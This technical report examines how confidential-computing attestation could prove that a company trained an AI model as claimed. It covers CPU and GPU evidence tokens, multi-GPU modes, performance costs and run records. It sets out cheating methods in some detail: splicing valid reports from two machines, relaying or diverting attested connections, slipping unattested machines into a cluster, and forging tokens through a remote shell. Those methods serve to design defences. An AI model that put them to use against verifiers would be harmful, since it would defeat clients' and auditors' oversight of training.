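A token records the result of one verifier applying one policy at a particular time. If the client later wants a stricter policy, or learns of a flaw in some firmware, the token may not contain the measurement needed to recheck the machine. Google's token for a plain SEV machine, for example, contains no measurements. A client that has the raw evidence can repeat the check or ask a different verifier to do it.

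In the passport model the client receives only the token, so it has to ask the company for the rest. It should keep:

- the CPU's report or quote, any vTPM quote, and their event logs
- the GPU's signed report
- all certificates, including the verifier's
- the reference files and the certificate-status responses from the day of the check
- the nonce, and the times when the client sent it and received the answer
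- the token itself

The draft by Kostal and colleagues has a field for the complete evidence, `ear_raw_evidence`, but it is optional.

In Intel's sample, the certificates behind NVIDIA's reference files expire in October and December 2027, so software that repeats the check in 2028 may report a failure. The client would have to judge the certificates as of the original date, which requires the old status responses. The evidence also doesn't prove when the chips signed it. The client knows when it chose the nonce, but a third party, such as a court or an auditor, would have to trust the client's records or ask for an independent timestamp.

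### Two valid reports, two machines

So far the company has shown the client a genuine CPU and a genuine GPU. Suppose it wants to cheat. It rents one confidential machine with an approved operating system, which will do no training, and a second machine with an H100 and a modified driver. It could then proceed as follows:

1. The client sends a nonce to the first machine.
2. The first machine's processor signs a report that contains the nonce.
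3. The first machine forwards the nonce to the second, whose GPU signs its own report.
4. The first machine sends both reports to the client.

Both signatures are genuine, both sets of measurements match and both reports contain the right nonce. But the approved operating system has never used that GPU. The company can train on the second machine, where the modified driver can replace data on its way to the GPU, or on a third machine that the client doesn't know about.

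The client can't detect this from the fields, because the CPU's report does not identify a GPU and the GPU's report does not identify a virtual machine. The GPU's identifier, `ueid`, also doesn't show which server holds the chip.

### Joining the reports with a hash

One remedy is to put a hash of one report into the other, but it matters which report contains the hash. If the GPU's nonce is a hash of the CPU's report, anybody with a copy of the CPU's report could have requested the GPU's report. Phala's link between a TDX quote and Google's vTPM quote has the same weakness.

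The opposite direction is better. A TDX quote has a 64-byte field, `report_data`, that only software inside the virtual machine can fill. The software could first obtain the GPU report and then set:

report_data = SHA-512(nonce ∥ public key ∥ GPU report)

The public key belongs to the machine's end of an encrypted connection with the client, so the client can confirm that it is connected to the machine that produced the quote. (CENSUS used a certificate this way in its test on Google Cloud, but left the GPU report out of the hash.) On Azure, the 64-byte slot for customer data could hold the same value.

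The processor's signature now shows that software in this virtual machine had the GPU report when it requested the quote, but the software might still have received the report over the network from the second machine. To rule this out, the client needs to know that the software accepts reports only from the GPU driver in the same machine, and that the driver is genuine. A genuine driver confirms which chip it is connected to by authenticating the GPU when it opens the encrypted session.

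The link between CPU and GPU is therefore only as trustworthy as the evidence about the guest's software. On a plain Azure or Google machine, the company administers the guest and could replace the program that collects the evidence. Confidential Space prevents this, but the client still relies on Google's image to read the GPU fields from the attached device.

### Intel's composite token

Intel calls its token "composite" because it combines claims from more than one protected environment and more than one verifier. The name alone does not show that the token ties the GPU to the virtual machine. The client software collects "independent evidence" from the virtual machine and from the GPU driver, and sends both in one request.

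Intel's documentation allows for a GPU in another server. It describes the GPU as "local or remote" and requires only that the GPU and its driver be on the same server. A valid composite token can therefore describe two machines even when nobody has cheated.

Intel's sample token has no field for whether the CPU and GPU belong together. The CPU's part contains the placeholder nonce "aaaaa", and the GPU's part contains a different 32-byte nonce. The service might derive one from the other, but a relying party can't tell from the token. The CPU's part also includes data that the virtual machine supplied, so trustworthy guest software could presumably add a hash of the GPU report there, but the client would have to arrange that itself.

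### A field for "bound together"

A draft from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA (Kostal and colleagues, latest version 19 July 2026) addresses the gap. Its token has separate parts for the processor, the guest's boot and each GPU, and a top-level field called `ear_all_submods_bound`. A value of "true" means that all the parts are provably bound to each other. The other possible values are "false" and "unknown".

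Intel's sample token lacks this statement. But the field is optional, and the draft doesn't specify how a verifier should establish that the value is true. Two verifiers could both write "true" after using methods of very different strength. The client would have to find out what the verifier did, or repeat the check with the raw evidence.

In the sample token, the field is "true", although the nonce in the GPU's part differs from the one at the top level. The token also lists only PCRs 0 to 7 as checked. On an Ubuntu machine with GRUB, that leaves out PCRs 8 and 9, which cover the kernel. Even if the "true" were reliable, this client would learn that the GPU belongs to a machine whose kernel nobody had checked.

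Another field, `ear_nvidia_purpose`, records why someone requested evidence from the GPU. A data-centre operator can query a GPU through a management channel without involving any virtual machine. The field lets a client reject a verdict obtained that way.

Kostal and colleagues assume that the machine gets its CPU and GPUs at deployment and keeps them for its whole life. If someone attached a new GPU to a running machine, the token would no longer be accurate. Under the draft, such changes "must be blocked", but the format has no field that reports whether they are. They also assume that the GPUs share no confidential data over direct links, which is a problem for training on several GPUs.

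The assumption is reasonable for the draft's main purpose, helping a relying party decide whether to release a secret at a given moment. It is less reasonable for a thirty-day training run, because the verdict reflects only when the verifier's evidence was collected, and any later change requires a full new attestation. A replacement GPU would not have the old session keys, so a genuine driver would have to start a new session with it. The client should therefore request a new token after every restart and compare the GPU identifiers in the underlying evidence.

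Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad (2026), in *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation*, start from the same gap one level down, in the physical server. They write that attesting a whole server today requires a separate transaction for each device, and that no signed document joins the answers. Their draft, from Microsoft and NVIDIA, gives this job to a security chip on the server:

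1. The verifier sends one new 32-byte nonce for all devices that can use one.
2. Each device produces its own evidence.
3. The security chip signs a token with the nonce, its own measurements and a hash of each device's evidence.
4. The verifier checks the chip's signature, the hashes and every device's own signature.

The program that collects the evidence can omit or mislabel a device but can't forge the device's signature. To detect an omission, the verifier needs a separate list of what the server should contain. Sun and colleagues' proposal is for the server's operator. It explicitly excludes attestation by tenants and protection against relaying on the server's internal connections, so it would not by itself tell the client which GPU the company's virtual machine uses.

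### Diverted connections

A client that tries to open an encrypted connection to the virtual machine can also end up connected to something else. TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind secure web pages, normally uses a certificate to identify the server. Some versions of "attested TLS" use attestation evidence instead.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two such protocols, one from Intel and one proposed for standardisation at the IETF. Both verify the server's software but not its identity. An attacker on the network can therefore divert a connection to any other server that runs the same software in a trusted execution environment. An attacker who has extracted the attestation key from a single machine anywhere in the world can divert connections to that machine and read the data.

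The attack needs that stolen key, so it does not make every attested connection insecure, but physical attacks such as TEE.Fail have made stealing one realistic. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that diversion is dangerous only when it leads to a machine where physical attacks are feasible, and proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines.

In the running example, the company itself might be the attacker. It could keep a compromised server in its office, forge a quote with approved measurements, and tell the client the server is in Google's data centre. Google's registry of processors offers some protection if the client uses it.

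A relay attack does not require a compromised processor key. The attacker obtains the secret that ties the evidence to a connection, forwards the client's challenge to a genuine machine and presents the answer as its own. Sardar reports in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that follow-up work found such attacks on products in use, one of which was rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the researchers tested seven ways of binding evidence to a connection, and none prevented relaying.

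Sardar proposes attesting the machine after the connection is established and including in the evidence a value derived from that connection's keys. As of July 2026, he knew of no attack on this method, but the formal proof was unfinished. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) instead describes a system that attests the origin of the server's key for the current session and holds back the client's sensitive traffic until the check succeeds. The evaluation used Hygon processors, so it does not show how the system performs on the confidential GPU machines discussed here.

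Either method would let the client identify the virtual machine it is connected to, but would not establish that the machine's GPU report came from its own GPU.

### Showing that the machine is in the provider's data centre

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) to show where an attested machine is located, which a chip maker's certificate does not reveal. They note that attackers have tampered with the memory bus for less than $1,000, and that Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from the protections they promise. A client therefore has good reason to ask who can physically reach the server.

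DCEA combines the processor's evidence with evidence from a TPM that the cloud provider certifies. In outline:

1. A physical TPM in the server records how the host started. Intel's Trusted Execution Technology extends this record to the hypervisor.
2. The virtual machine's vTPM has a signing key that is usable only if the host started in the expected state.
3. The vTPM and the TDX module each record the virtual machine's boot.
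4. Software inside the virtual machine cryptographically links the TDX quote to the TPM evidence.
5. The verifier checks both certificate chains, one from Intel and one from the provider, and compares the two records of the boot.

The comparison works because the registers overlap. PCRs 1 and 7 correspond to RTMR[0], PCRs 2 to 5 to RTMR[1], and PCRs 8 to 15 to RTMR[2]. If the values don't match directly, software in the virtual machine recalculates them from the event log. The cryptographic link is still essential because matching values alone wouldn't distinguish two machines started from the same image.

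Rezabek and colleagues formally prove that the design resists attacks that combine valid evidence from different machines, even if the host's software is malicious. They built it on bare-metal TDX servers at Google Cloud. The design also covers ordinary managed virtual machines, but only the bare-metal version verifies the hypervisor.

The client has to trust the provider to guard its servers and to issue TPM certificates only for machines in its own facilities. Rezabek and colleagues defend this trust by arguing that a provider that attacked its own hardware would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. The argument is convincing for the running example, where the provider has no stake in the checkpoint. It would not satisfy a customer who wants protection from the provider or from a government that can compel the provider. If the link to the provider's TPM fails,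 the client has only the processor's ordinary guarantees.

DCEA doesn't suit Azure's current confidential GPU machine. SEV-SNP has no registers like Intel's RTMRs, and a paravisor's measurements don't overlap with the guest's in the way the method requires. Google's A3 machine is a closer match because it has both TDX and a vTPM from the provider. Even there, DCEA would locate only the processor and its virtual machine, so the client would still have to link the H100's report to them through software it trusts.

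## Can a training run on several GPUs or machines be attested?

NVIDIA's hardware can put eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine and produce signed evidence about each of them. Azure and Google Cloud rent confidential machines with only one GPU. Alibaba Cloud documents an eight-GPU machine, but none of these providers documents a way to attest a cluster of machines as a unit.

GPUs that train a model together constantly exchange data. In data-parallel training, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples. It calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how each weight should change. The GPUs then average their gradients, in an operation called an all-reduce, so that all the copies stay identical. If a model is too large for one GPU, developers split the weights across several, and these GPUs also exchange intermediate results. Within a server, this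 traffic usually runs over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, and through switch chips called NVSwitches. Between servers, it crosses a network.

Averaging gradients is a problem for the client in the running example, because a gradient from one GPU changes the weights on all the others. The company could attest seven GPUs and let an eighth train on forbidden data. The seven would receive only numbers, which wouldn't show what data produced them. The evidence therefore has to cover every GPU that takes part.

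### What NVIDIA's hardware supports

Single-GPU passthrough (SPT) gives a confidential virtual machine one GPU. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, multi-GPU operations do not work in this mode. The same release lets a server host several confidential virtual machines, each with its own GPU, so a provider can divide an eight-GPU server among eight customers.

Protected PCIe (PPCIe) is a mode for Hopper GPUs such as the H100 and H200. It gives all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches in a server to one confidential virtual machine. Traffic between the processor and the GPUs over PCIe is still encrypted, but NVIDIA removed encryption from the NVLink traffic between GPUs to improve performance.

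Gradients therefore pass through the switches in readable form, so the client needs to know what state the switches are in. NVIDIA's attestation for this mode measures both the GPUs and the switches. A complete set of evidence has eight GPU reports, four switch reports and the processor's evidence. The client also has to confirm that the GPUs and switches are all in the same server.

A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that someone with physical access to the server could attack the unencrypted links. The reply lists obstacles that make an attack harder but do not rule it out. Equipment that can decode NVLink may be hard to obtain, the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board, and the change might slow or corrupt transfers enough for the user to notice. The risk to the client would be greater if the company owned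 the server instead of renting it.

PPCIe can also interrupt long runs. Each encrypted transfer between the processor and a GPU uses up a counter value that must never repeat under the same key. If the values run out, transfers fail and the program crashes. NVIDIA's software can't replace the keys during a run in this mode, so the company would have to shut down and relaunch the virtual machine. That would split the run across two boots, each with its own evidence.

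Blackwell, the next generation, has a multi-GPU mode that also encrypts NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur say it supports up to eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. Dedicated hardware encrypts the traffic at close to full speed, according to a reply in another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* The switches then carry only encrypted data, so the client has less reason to worry about them.

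This mode became usable gradually. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes still limited Blackwell to one GPU per confidential machine. A user in the forum thread later confirmed that eight B200 GPUs worked with NVLink encryption under driver version 590. By 2026, NVIDIA's reference design for confidential containers listed multi-GPU passthrough on the B200 as supported. In that design, all the GPUs on a server must go to a single virtual machine, so a provider couldn't rent out four GPUs from an eight-GPU server in this mode.

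### What the clouds rent

As of late November 2026, Azure's only generally available confidential GPU size had one H100. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* page, which mentions changes due between August and November 2026, lists two confidential machine types with GPUs. Each has one GPU, and the page states that these machines "don't support the creation of clusters for multi-node workloads." Google's Confidential Space is more restrictive and accepts only an H100 in SPT mode.

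Google's programming interface provides for multi-GPU attestation that the machines it rents do not yet offer. Google Cloud documents a format for NVIDIA evidence that covers both GPUs and NVSwitches and has three alternative fields: `spt`, `ppcie` and `mpt`. The last stands for "Multi-GPU Secure Passthrough", presumably the Blackwell mode. The fields suggest that Google has prepared for multi-GPU evidence, but they do not show that a customer can rent a machine that produces it.

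The composite token in the draft by Kostal and colleagues can list several GPUs, but the draft assumes that those GPUs share nothing confidential over NVLink. An all-reduce on private data would break that assumption.

| Mode | GPUs in one confidential machine | Traffic between GPUs | Device evidence | Who rents it, late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPT | One | None | One GPU report | Azure, Google Cloud, Alibaba Cloud |
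| PPCIe (Hopper) | Eight, with four switches | Unencrypted | Eight GPU reports and four switch reports | Alibaba Cloud |
| Multi-GPU (Blackwell) | Up to eight | Encrypted | A report from each GPU | Unconfirmed |
| Rack-scale (Vera Rubin) | Unconfirmed; 72 in the rack | Encrypted | Unconfirmed | Azure has a technology preview, demonstrated on four GPUs |

The Alibaba entries are based on documentation from March 2026. Other providers may offer more than the table shows. Techedt's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius and IBM Cloud. Adopting the technology doesn't mean a company sells a particular machine, and the list doesn't include sizes or GPU counts.

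### How much training fits on one GPU

Memory limits the size of the model. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps two running averages for every parameter (weight). In a common set-up that mixes 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, each parameter needs about 16 bytes:

| Item | Bytes per parameter |
| --- | --- |
| Weight, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Gradient, in 16 bits | 2 |
| More precise copy of the weight, in 32 bits | 4 |
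| Adam's two running averages, in 32 bits each | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

An H100 with 80 GB of memory can therefore hold at most 80 × 10⁹ / 16 = 5 billion parameters. Azure's version has 94 GB, which raises the limit to about 5.9 billion. The practical limit is lower because the GPU must also store activations, the intermediate results it uses to calculate the gradients.

The company in the running example could fine-tune a larger model if it trained only a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed. A fixed weight needs only 2 bytes, so 80 GB could hold up to 40 billion of them, but the added weights and activations also need some of that memory.

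Time limits the amount of training. Under Google's flex-start plan, Google Cloud caps a run at 604,800 seconds, or seven days. Suppose that the H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is roughly 40% of its advertised peak for 16-bit arithmetic. The total is:

604,800 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. A model with 1 billion parameters could therefore process

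2.4 × 10²⁰ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 40 billion tokens

in one seven-day run. That is plenty for most fine-tuning, and enough to train a small model from scratch.

A seven-day run on one H100 is tiny compared with the largest training runs. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At the assumed rate, one H100 would need about 41,000 seven-day runs, or roughly 790 years, to reach that threshold. Reaching it in 90 days would take about 3,200 H100s, or 400 eight-GPU servers.

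A single eight-GPU server eases the memory limit more than the time limit. If the company split the training state evenly across eight 80 GB GPUs, the memory limit would rise to 40 billion parameters. In thirty days, eight H100s could perform about 8.3 × 10²¹ operations, or 1/1,200 of 10²⁵. Alibaba's machines would probably perform fewer if their unnamed GPU is the slower H20.

### How much confidential mode slows training

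Two studies of training on several GPUs reached very different results, mainly because one imitated the encryption in software and the other used Blackwell's hardware.

In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied data-parallel training with encrypted traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA had not released a driver for this, so the researchers wrote encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs. They first compared this imitation with real confidential mode on one H100. The running times differed by 13 to 16% for two image models and by an average of 1.3% for language models.

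Their explanation of the cost starts with the way GPUs usually perform an all-reduce. The GPUs form a ring and pass pieces of the gradient around it. With *n* GPUs, adding up the pieces takes *n* − 1 steps, and distributing the totals takes another *n* − 1. At each step, every GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives. The training software also divides the gradient into *k* separate all-reduces, so that communication can start before the calculation has finished. Each GPU therefore performs this many rounds of encryption or decryption per training step:

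4 × *k* × (*n* − 1)

GPT2-XL, a language model, needed 142 all-reduces per step, so four GPUs perform 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 rounds each. Splitting the gradient normally saves time, but here it adds encryption work.

On four GPUs, training steps took 8.68 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long for GPT2-XL. On eight GPUs, they took about 16 times as long on average. Lee and colleagues then combined the gradients into fewer, larger transfers, which reduced the slowdown for GPT2-XL to 1.62 times on two GPUs and 3.03 times on four.

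These figures can't be used to predict the speed of either mode NVIDIA later released, because PPCIe leaves NVLink unencrypted and Blackwell encrypts it in dedicated hardware. The GPT-2 tests also processed only one example per GPU at a time, so there was little computation to offset the time spent on communication. The study still helps explain why NVIDIA gave up NVLink encryption on Hopper.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the real hardware. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and so has an interest in low numbers. They used one server with Intel TDX and eight B200 GPUs, and ran each job with confidential mode on and off:

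| Training job on eight B200s | Time per step, confidential | Time per step, ordinary | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 15.8 s | 13.95 s | 13% |
| Same model, 8-bit numbers | 18.0 s | 14.5 s | 24% |
| 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 2.40 s | 2.16 s | 11% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. The paper's summary gives a training overhead of 10 to 13%, which leaves out the larger 8-bit result. The company could avoid the 8-bit overhead by training with 16-bit numbers, which were also faster in the ordinary runs.

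Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs and found that calculations ran at full speed. In a separate test on four GPUs, all-reduce bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 GB per second. They list this as a 10% loss, but it is about 16%.

A run on one GPU has no such traffic, so it should lose less. Asad and Grunseid didn't test this for training, but they found that starting each task on the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. This delay would slow a training program that launches many very short tasks more than one that launches fewer, longer tasks.

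### Why inference figures can mislead

Most published measurements are of inference, or running a finished model. GPUs often communicate less during inference than during training, so the slowdowns measured for inference are a poor guide to those in training.

| Source | Set-up | Cost of confidential mode for inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, tuned software, long answers | About 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight |
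| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, short answers | Up to about 14% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unmodified software | 34 to 39% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 server, one large model | 1 to 7.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100, swapping models in and out | Ordinary mode had 45 to 70% higher throughput |

The B300 results come from NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, which advertises up to 98% of an ordinary system's performance. In its table, the performance loss depends on the number of simultaneous requests and prompt length, and reaches 7.5% in the worst case.

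*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) measured a much larger performance penalty because its tests repeatedly replaced the model in GPU memory, sending each replacement over the encrypted connection from the processor. A training run normally loads its starting weights once, so encrypted transfers would slow it mainly when it saves checkpoints. If a company kept part of the training state in the processor's memory to fit a larger model on one GPU, the slowdown would occur at every step.

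### Evidence from every machine

Attesting a cluster begins with attesting each machine in it. For the run on 3,200 H100s, a full round of evidence from 400 PPCIe servers would include 400 processor quotes, 3,200 GPU reports and 1,600 switch reports. A client that wanted a round every hour for 90 days would have to check about 11 million quotes and reports.

Software could handle that volume, but some checks will fail even when the company has done nothing wrong. Almost no large run would pass if one missing report invalidated the whole run, but if missing reports had no consequences, the company could leave out a machine it wanted to hide.

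NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. That suits an inference service that must pass attestation once before it receives a decryption key, but not a long training run.

### A fixed list of members

Four hundred valid sets of evidence wouldn't show that those 400 machines trained the model together, or that no other machine joined them. The cluster needs a list of members that every machine enforces. One way to build it would be:

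1. Each machine starts from a known image, collects its GPU and switch reports, and creates a key pair.
2. It requests a processor quote that contains the client's nonce and a hash of its public key and device reports.
3. A coordinator, which is itself an attested machine, checks the evidence. It then signs a list of all the members, with their public keys and GPU identifiers.
4. Every machine adds a hash of the list to a measurement register before training starts.
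5. During training, each machine exchanges gradients only over encrypted connections with keys on the list.

The client would ask every listed machine for a new quote and check that the register contains the same list. An unlisted machine could not contribute gradients, because the listed machines would refuse its connection.

On plain virtual machines, the company could modify the software to record the approved list but still accept gradients from elsewhere. Every machine in the cluster therefore needs an image that locks the company out, as Confidential Space does for one machine.

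Known work on this problem is at an early stage. In an abstract for a June 2026 conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026) of NVIDIA mention a multi-node solution and the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system. They say one difficulty NVIDIA has met is binding separate components together to prevent relay and substitution attacks.

### Protecting the traffic between machines

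Large clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. NVIDIA lists this feature as incompatible with confidential computing on its August 2025 software, and Asad and Grunseid found it blocked on their Blackwell server. Gradients therefore have to take a longer route:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and copies it to its own virtual machine.
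2. The virtual machine decrypts the data, encrypts it again for the other machine and sends it over the network.
3. The receiving virtual machine decrypts the data and encrypts it for its own GPU.
4. The receiving GPU decrypts it.

The second encryption is necessary because the host can read the memory that a virtual machine shares with an ordinary network card. Authentication matters as much as secrecy, because someone who could alter the gradients could change the model without touching any attested machine.

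The link between processor and GPU is slow in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second for each GPU, and more processor threads did not help. If many one-GPU machines train a 5-billion-parameter model together, the gradient takes up 10 GB, and a ring all-reduce makes each GPU send and receive nearly twice that. At 10 GB per second, this takes about two seconds in each direction for every step, not counting network delay. Lee and colleagues also expect the processor's encryption to become the main bottleneck once training extends beyond one server, though they did not measure it.

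A newer standard, TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol), could remove the detour. It lets a confidential virtual machine admit a device directly into its protected area over an encrypted connection. If both the GPU and the network card supported TDISP, they could exchange data without the bounce buffers. Asad and Grunseid expect this to make GPUDirect RDMA possible in confidential mode, but their system lacked the necessary support.

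On 18 November 2026, Microsoft demonstrated TDISP with Azure Boost, its custom hardware for networking and storage, at up to 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second. That is five times the bandwidth Asad and Grunseid measured to one GPU. The announcement was about Intel TDX machines and did not include a confidential GPU cluster.

### When a machine is replaced

Hardware failures are routine in large clusters, so the list of members will change during a long run. If one of the 400 servers failed on the twelfth day, the coordinator would have to remove that server's key from the list and attest a replacement before sending it any weights. The coordinator would then sign a new version of the list that includes the training step at which the change takes effect. The remaining machines would add the hash of the new list to their registers and close their connections to the failed server.

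A measurement register keeps its earlier entries, so the client could later see both lists and the order in which they applied. If the company could skip this procedure, it could easily fake a failure to bring in an unattested machine. A restart of the whole cluster is harder to handle because it clears the registers, so the client needs another way to link the sessions before and after it.

### Would a rack-scale system be enough?

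NVIDIA says its Rubin platform provides the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. The Vera Rubin NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one rack and encrypts the traffic between them, so NVIDIA's system would protect many of the connections that now cross an ordinary network. The client would still need evidence about each component, but could rely on fewer custom-built links between machines.

As of November 2026, customers could not rely on this in a rented machine. Vera Rubin systems were already running in Azure's data centres, according to Salvator, but confidential computing on them was still in preview.

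One rack may also be too small for the largest runs. To complete 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, each of the 72 GPUs would have to sustain about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second, about 45 times the rate assumed above for an H100. If Rubin GPUs cannot sustain that rate, such a run would span several racks and again need a list of members and protected traffic between the racks.

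## What must be added before the evidence describes a training run?

Claims 4 to 7 on the client's list concern a program, its data, a period of time and an output file. The evidence described so far identifies only a platform and, in Confidential Space, a container with its starting arguments. To support those claims, the training program has to record its own run, and the attestation has to cover the program and the record together.

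### A fine-tuning run in Confidential Space

Suppose the company fine-tunes an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on 52,000 examples, using Google's locked-down image and one H100. A reviewer whom the client trusts has read the training program, built the container from its source and noted the digest. The run then goes as follows:

1. The client sends the company a random nonce. The company passes it to the container as an environment variable, `RUN_NONCE`, when it starts the machine.
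2. The program copies the starting weights and the dataset into the machine's protected memory and hashes both copies.
3. It trains on those copies. With three passes over the data and 32 examples per step, this takes 52,000 × 3 / 32 = 4,875 steps.
4. It hashes the finished checkpoint, then writes it to storage outside the machine.
5. It writes a run record, a small text file with the entries below, and hashes that too.
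6. It requests an attestation token and supplies the two hashes, of the checkpoint and of the run record, as nonces.
7. The company sends the client the checkpoint, the run record and the token.

| Entry in the run record | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Starting weights | SHA-256 hash of the model files |
| Dataset | SHA-256 hash of the data file |
| Settings | Learning rate 0.0002, three passes, random seed 17 |
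| Steps completed | 4,875 |
| Checkpoint | SHA-256 hash of the output file |

A program in Confidential Space requests tokens through a local socket, a connection point inside the machine. Google Cloud's list of token claims allows 8 to 88 bytes for each nonce, while its guide to requesting tokens allows 10 to 74. A SHA-256 hash written as 64 hexadecimal characters fits both ranges.

Google's verifier copies the nonces into the token without checking what they represent. Its signature therefore shows that code in this container requested a token containing this value, but not that the value is the hash of a newly trained checkpoint. The client relies on the reviewer's reading of the program to establish that.

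The client verifies the token, hashes the two files it received and compares the results with the nonces. It can then draw these conclusions:

| Conclusion | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| The approved container ran on a production image with the listed arguments | Google's signature |
| The container started after the client chose its nonce and requested the token at the issue time | Google's signature, because the token lists `RUN_NONCE` and the time |
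| The program trained with these settings, on data and weights with these hashes | An honest, correct program |
| The delivered checkpoint is the output of that run | An honest, correct program, and the client's own hash of the file |
| The data contains nothing forbidden | Nothing so far |

The last conclusion is difficult to establish because the company doesn't want to show its data to the client. A hash lets the client recognise a dataset that an auditor has already examined. Alternatively, the program can test the data inside the machine, for example by counting the documents that match a list of forbidden ones, and add the result to the run record. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that attests this kind of calculation, such as the distribution of an attribute across a dataset, without revealing the dataset.

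### How the company could still cheat

If the program downloads a script or library after it starts, the digest stays the same whatever the file contains. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* treats attacks through a workload's third-party dependencies as out of scope and assumes that someone has audited the container. Packing all the code into the image closes this gap, as does including a hash of each download in the image and rejecting files that don't match. The starting weights need the same protection, because some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain code that runs when a program opens the file.

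The company might also try to change how the container starts. Labels in the image control this, according to Google Cloud's *Launch policies*. By default, whoever runs the machine cannot replace the image's command or give the container extra Linux privileges, and can set only the environment variables that the image permits. In the example, the image should permit only `RUN_NONCE`. The company wrote these labels, but the reviewer can check them because the digest covers them.

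Suppose the program's data path names a storage bucket that the company can edit. If the program hashed the files in the bucket and then read them again for training, the company could replace them in between. Google Cloud warns that the operator can also change the contents of an attached disk at any time. The program in the example avoids this problem by hashing the copy it trains on.

A dataset too large for memory needs another method. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes a Merkle tree, which hashes each sample together with its label and then combines the hashes in pairs until one root hash is left. The trainer compares the root with a signed value before loading any data and stops if they differ. A program could also recheck each sample on reading it, which takes about 20 more hashes per sample in a dataset of a million.

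Many training programs can resume from a saved checkpoint. The company could train a model on another machine, load it as if to resume, run no further steps and have the program hash it. A program can prevent this by requesting a token only for weights it has just trained and always recording the hash of the weights it started from. If the company presents the outside model as the starting weights and trains it for one step, the recorded starting hash will not match the hash of the published model, so the client has to compare the two.

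The program should also hash the checkpoint before it leaves protected memory, since the company could replace a checkpoint on outside storage before the program reads it back. *Sentry* (2025) goes further and signs a checkpoint while it is still in GPU memory.

Google's production image doesn't let the company log in, but the company could put a remote shell in its container. It could then use the shell to request a token for any hash, because Google mentions no limit in its instructions on which program in the container may use the socket. The container should therefore have no remote shell, notebook server or other tool that accepts commands. The client also has to reject debug images because, according to Google Cloud, they let the operator open a shell in the container.

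The company could even compromise the workload with a data file that exploits a bug in the program that reads it. Google leaves defence against malformed data to the workload, so the program should use a simple file format and strictly check that each file follows it.

### The same run on a plain Azure machine

On Azure's GPU machine, the boot registers are the same whatever the company starts after it logs in. Installing the training software at that stage is ordinary practice. NVFlare's *Azure Confidential Virtual Machine Deployment Guide* has the user create a machine from a standard Ubuntu image, log in, and only then install NVFlare, NVIDIA's software for training a model across several organisations. The guide uses a machine without a GPU, but on one with a GPU, the same order of steps would also leave NVFlare out of the boot registers.

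The company can extend the measurements in three ways. In *Full Trust Alchemist*, Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues (2025) built a system that uses the first two on AMD SEV-SNP.

The first addition is a measured root filesystem, which is a read-only disk image containing the operating system, the NVIDIA driver and the training program. dm-verity, described earlier, protects the disk, and its root hash goes on the kernel's command line. On an Azure machine with the GRUB bootloader, a different disk image would therefore change PCR 8. In Galanou and colleagues' test, checking a 2.6 GB filesystem at boot took 2.6 seconds. At that rate, a 20 GB image with NVIDIA's libraries would take about 20 seconds. It is unconfirmed whether Azure's confidential GPU size accepts such a custom image.

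The second addition is file measurement with IMA, which extends PCR 10. With a suitable policy, the log would include `train.py` and its settings file. It would not include a learning rate set on the command line or code typed into Python's interactive prompt, because neither is a file.

IMA can slow a busy machine considerably. Galanou and colleagues found that it made one build of the Linux kernel about 5% slower and 64 simultaneous builds 62% slower. Software builds open many small files, so IMA would probably slow a training run less, but the researchers left testing of machine-learning workloads for future work.

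The third addition is a measured launcher, a small program on the measured filesystem that hashes a container and its arguments, extends PCR 15 with the hash, and then starts the container. It does the same job as Google's launcher in Confidential Space. The training program can then write the client's nonce and the hash of its run record to Azure's 64-byte slot for customer data, and the AMD processor's signature will cover both.

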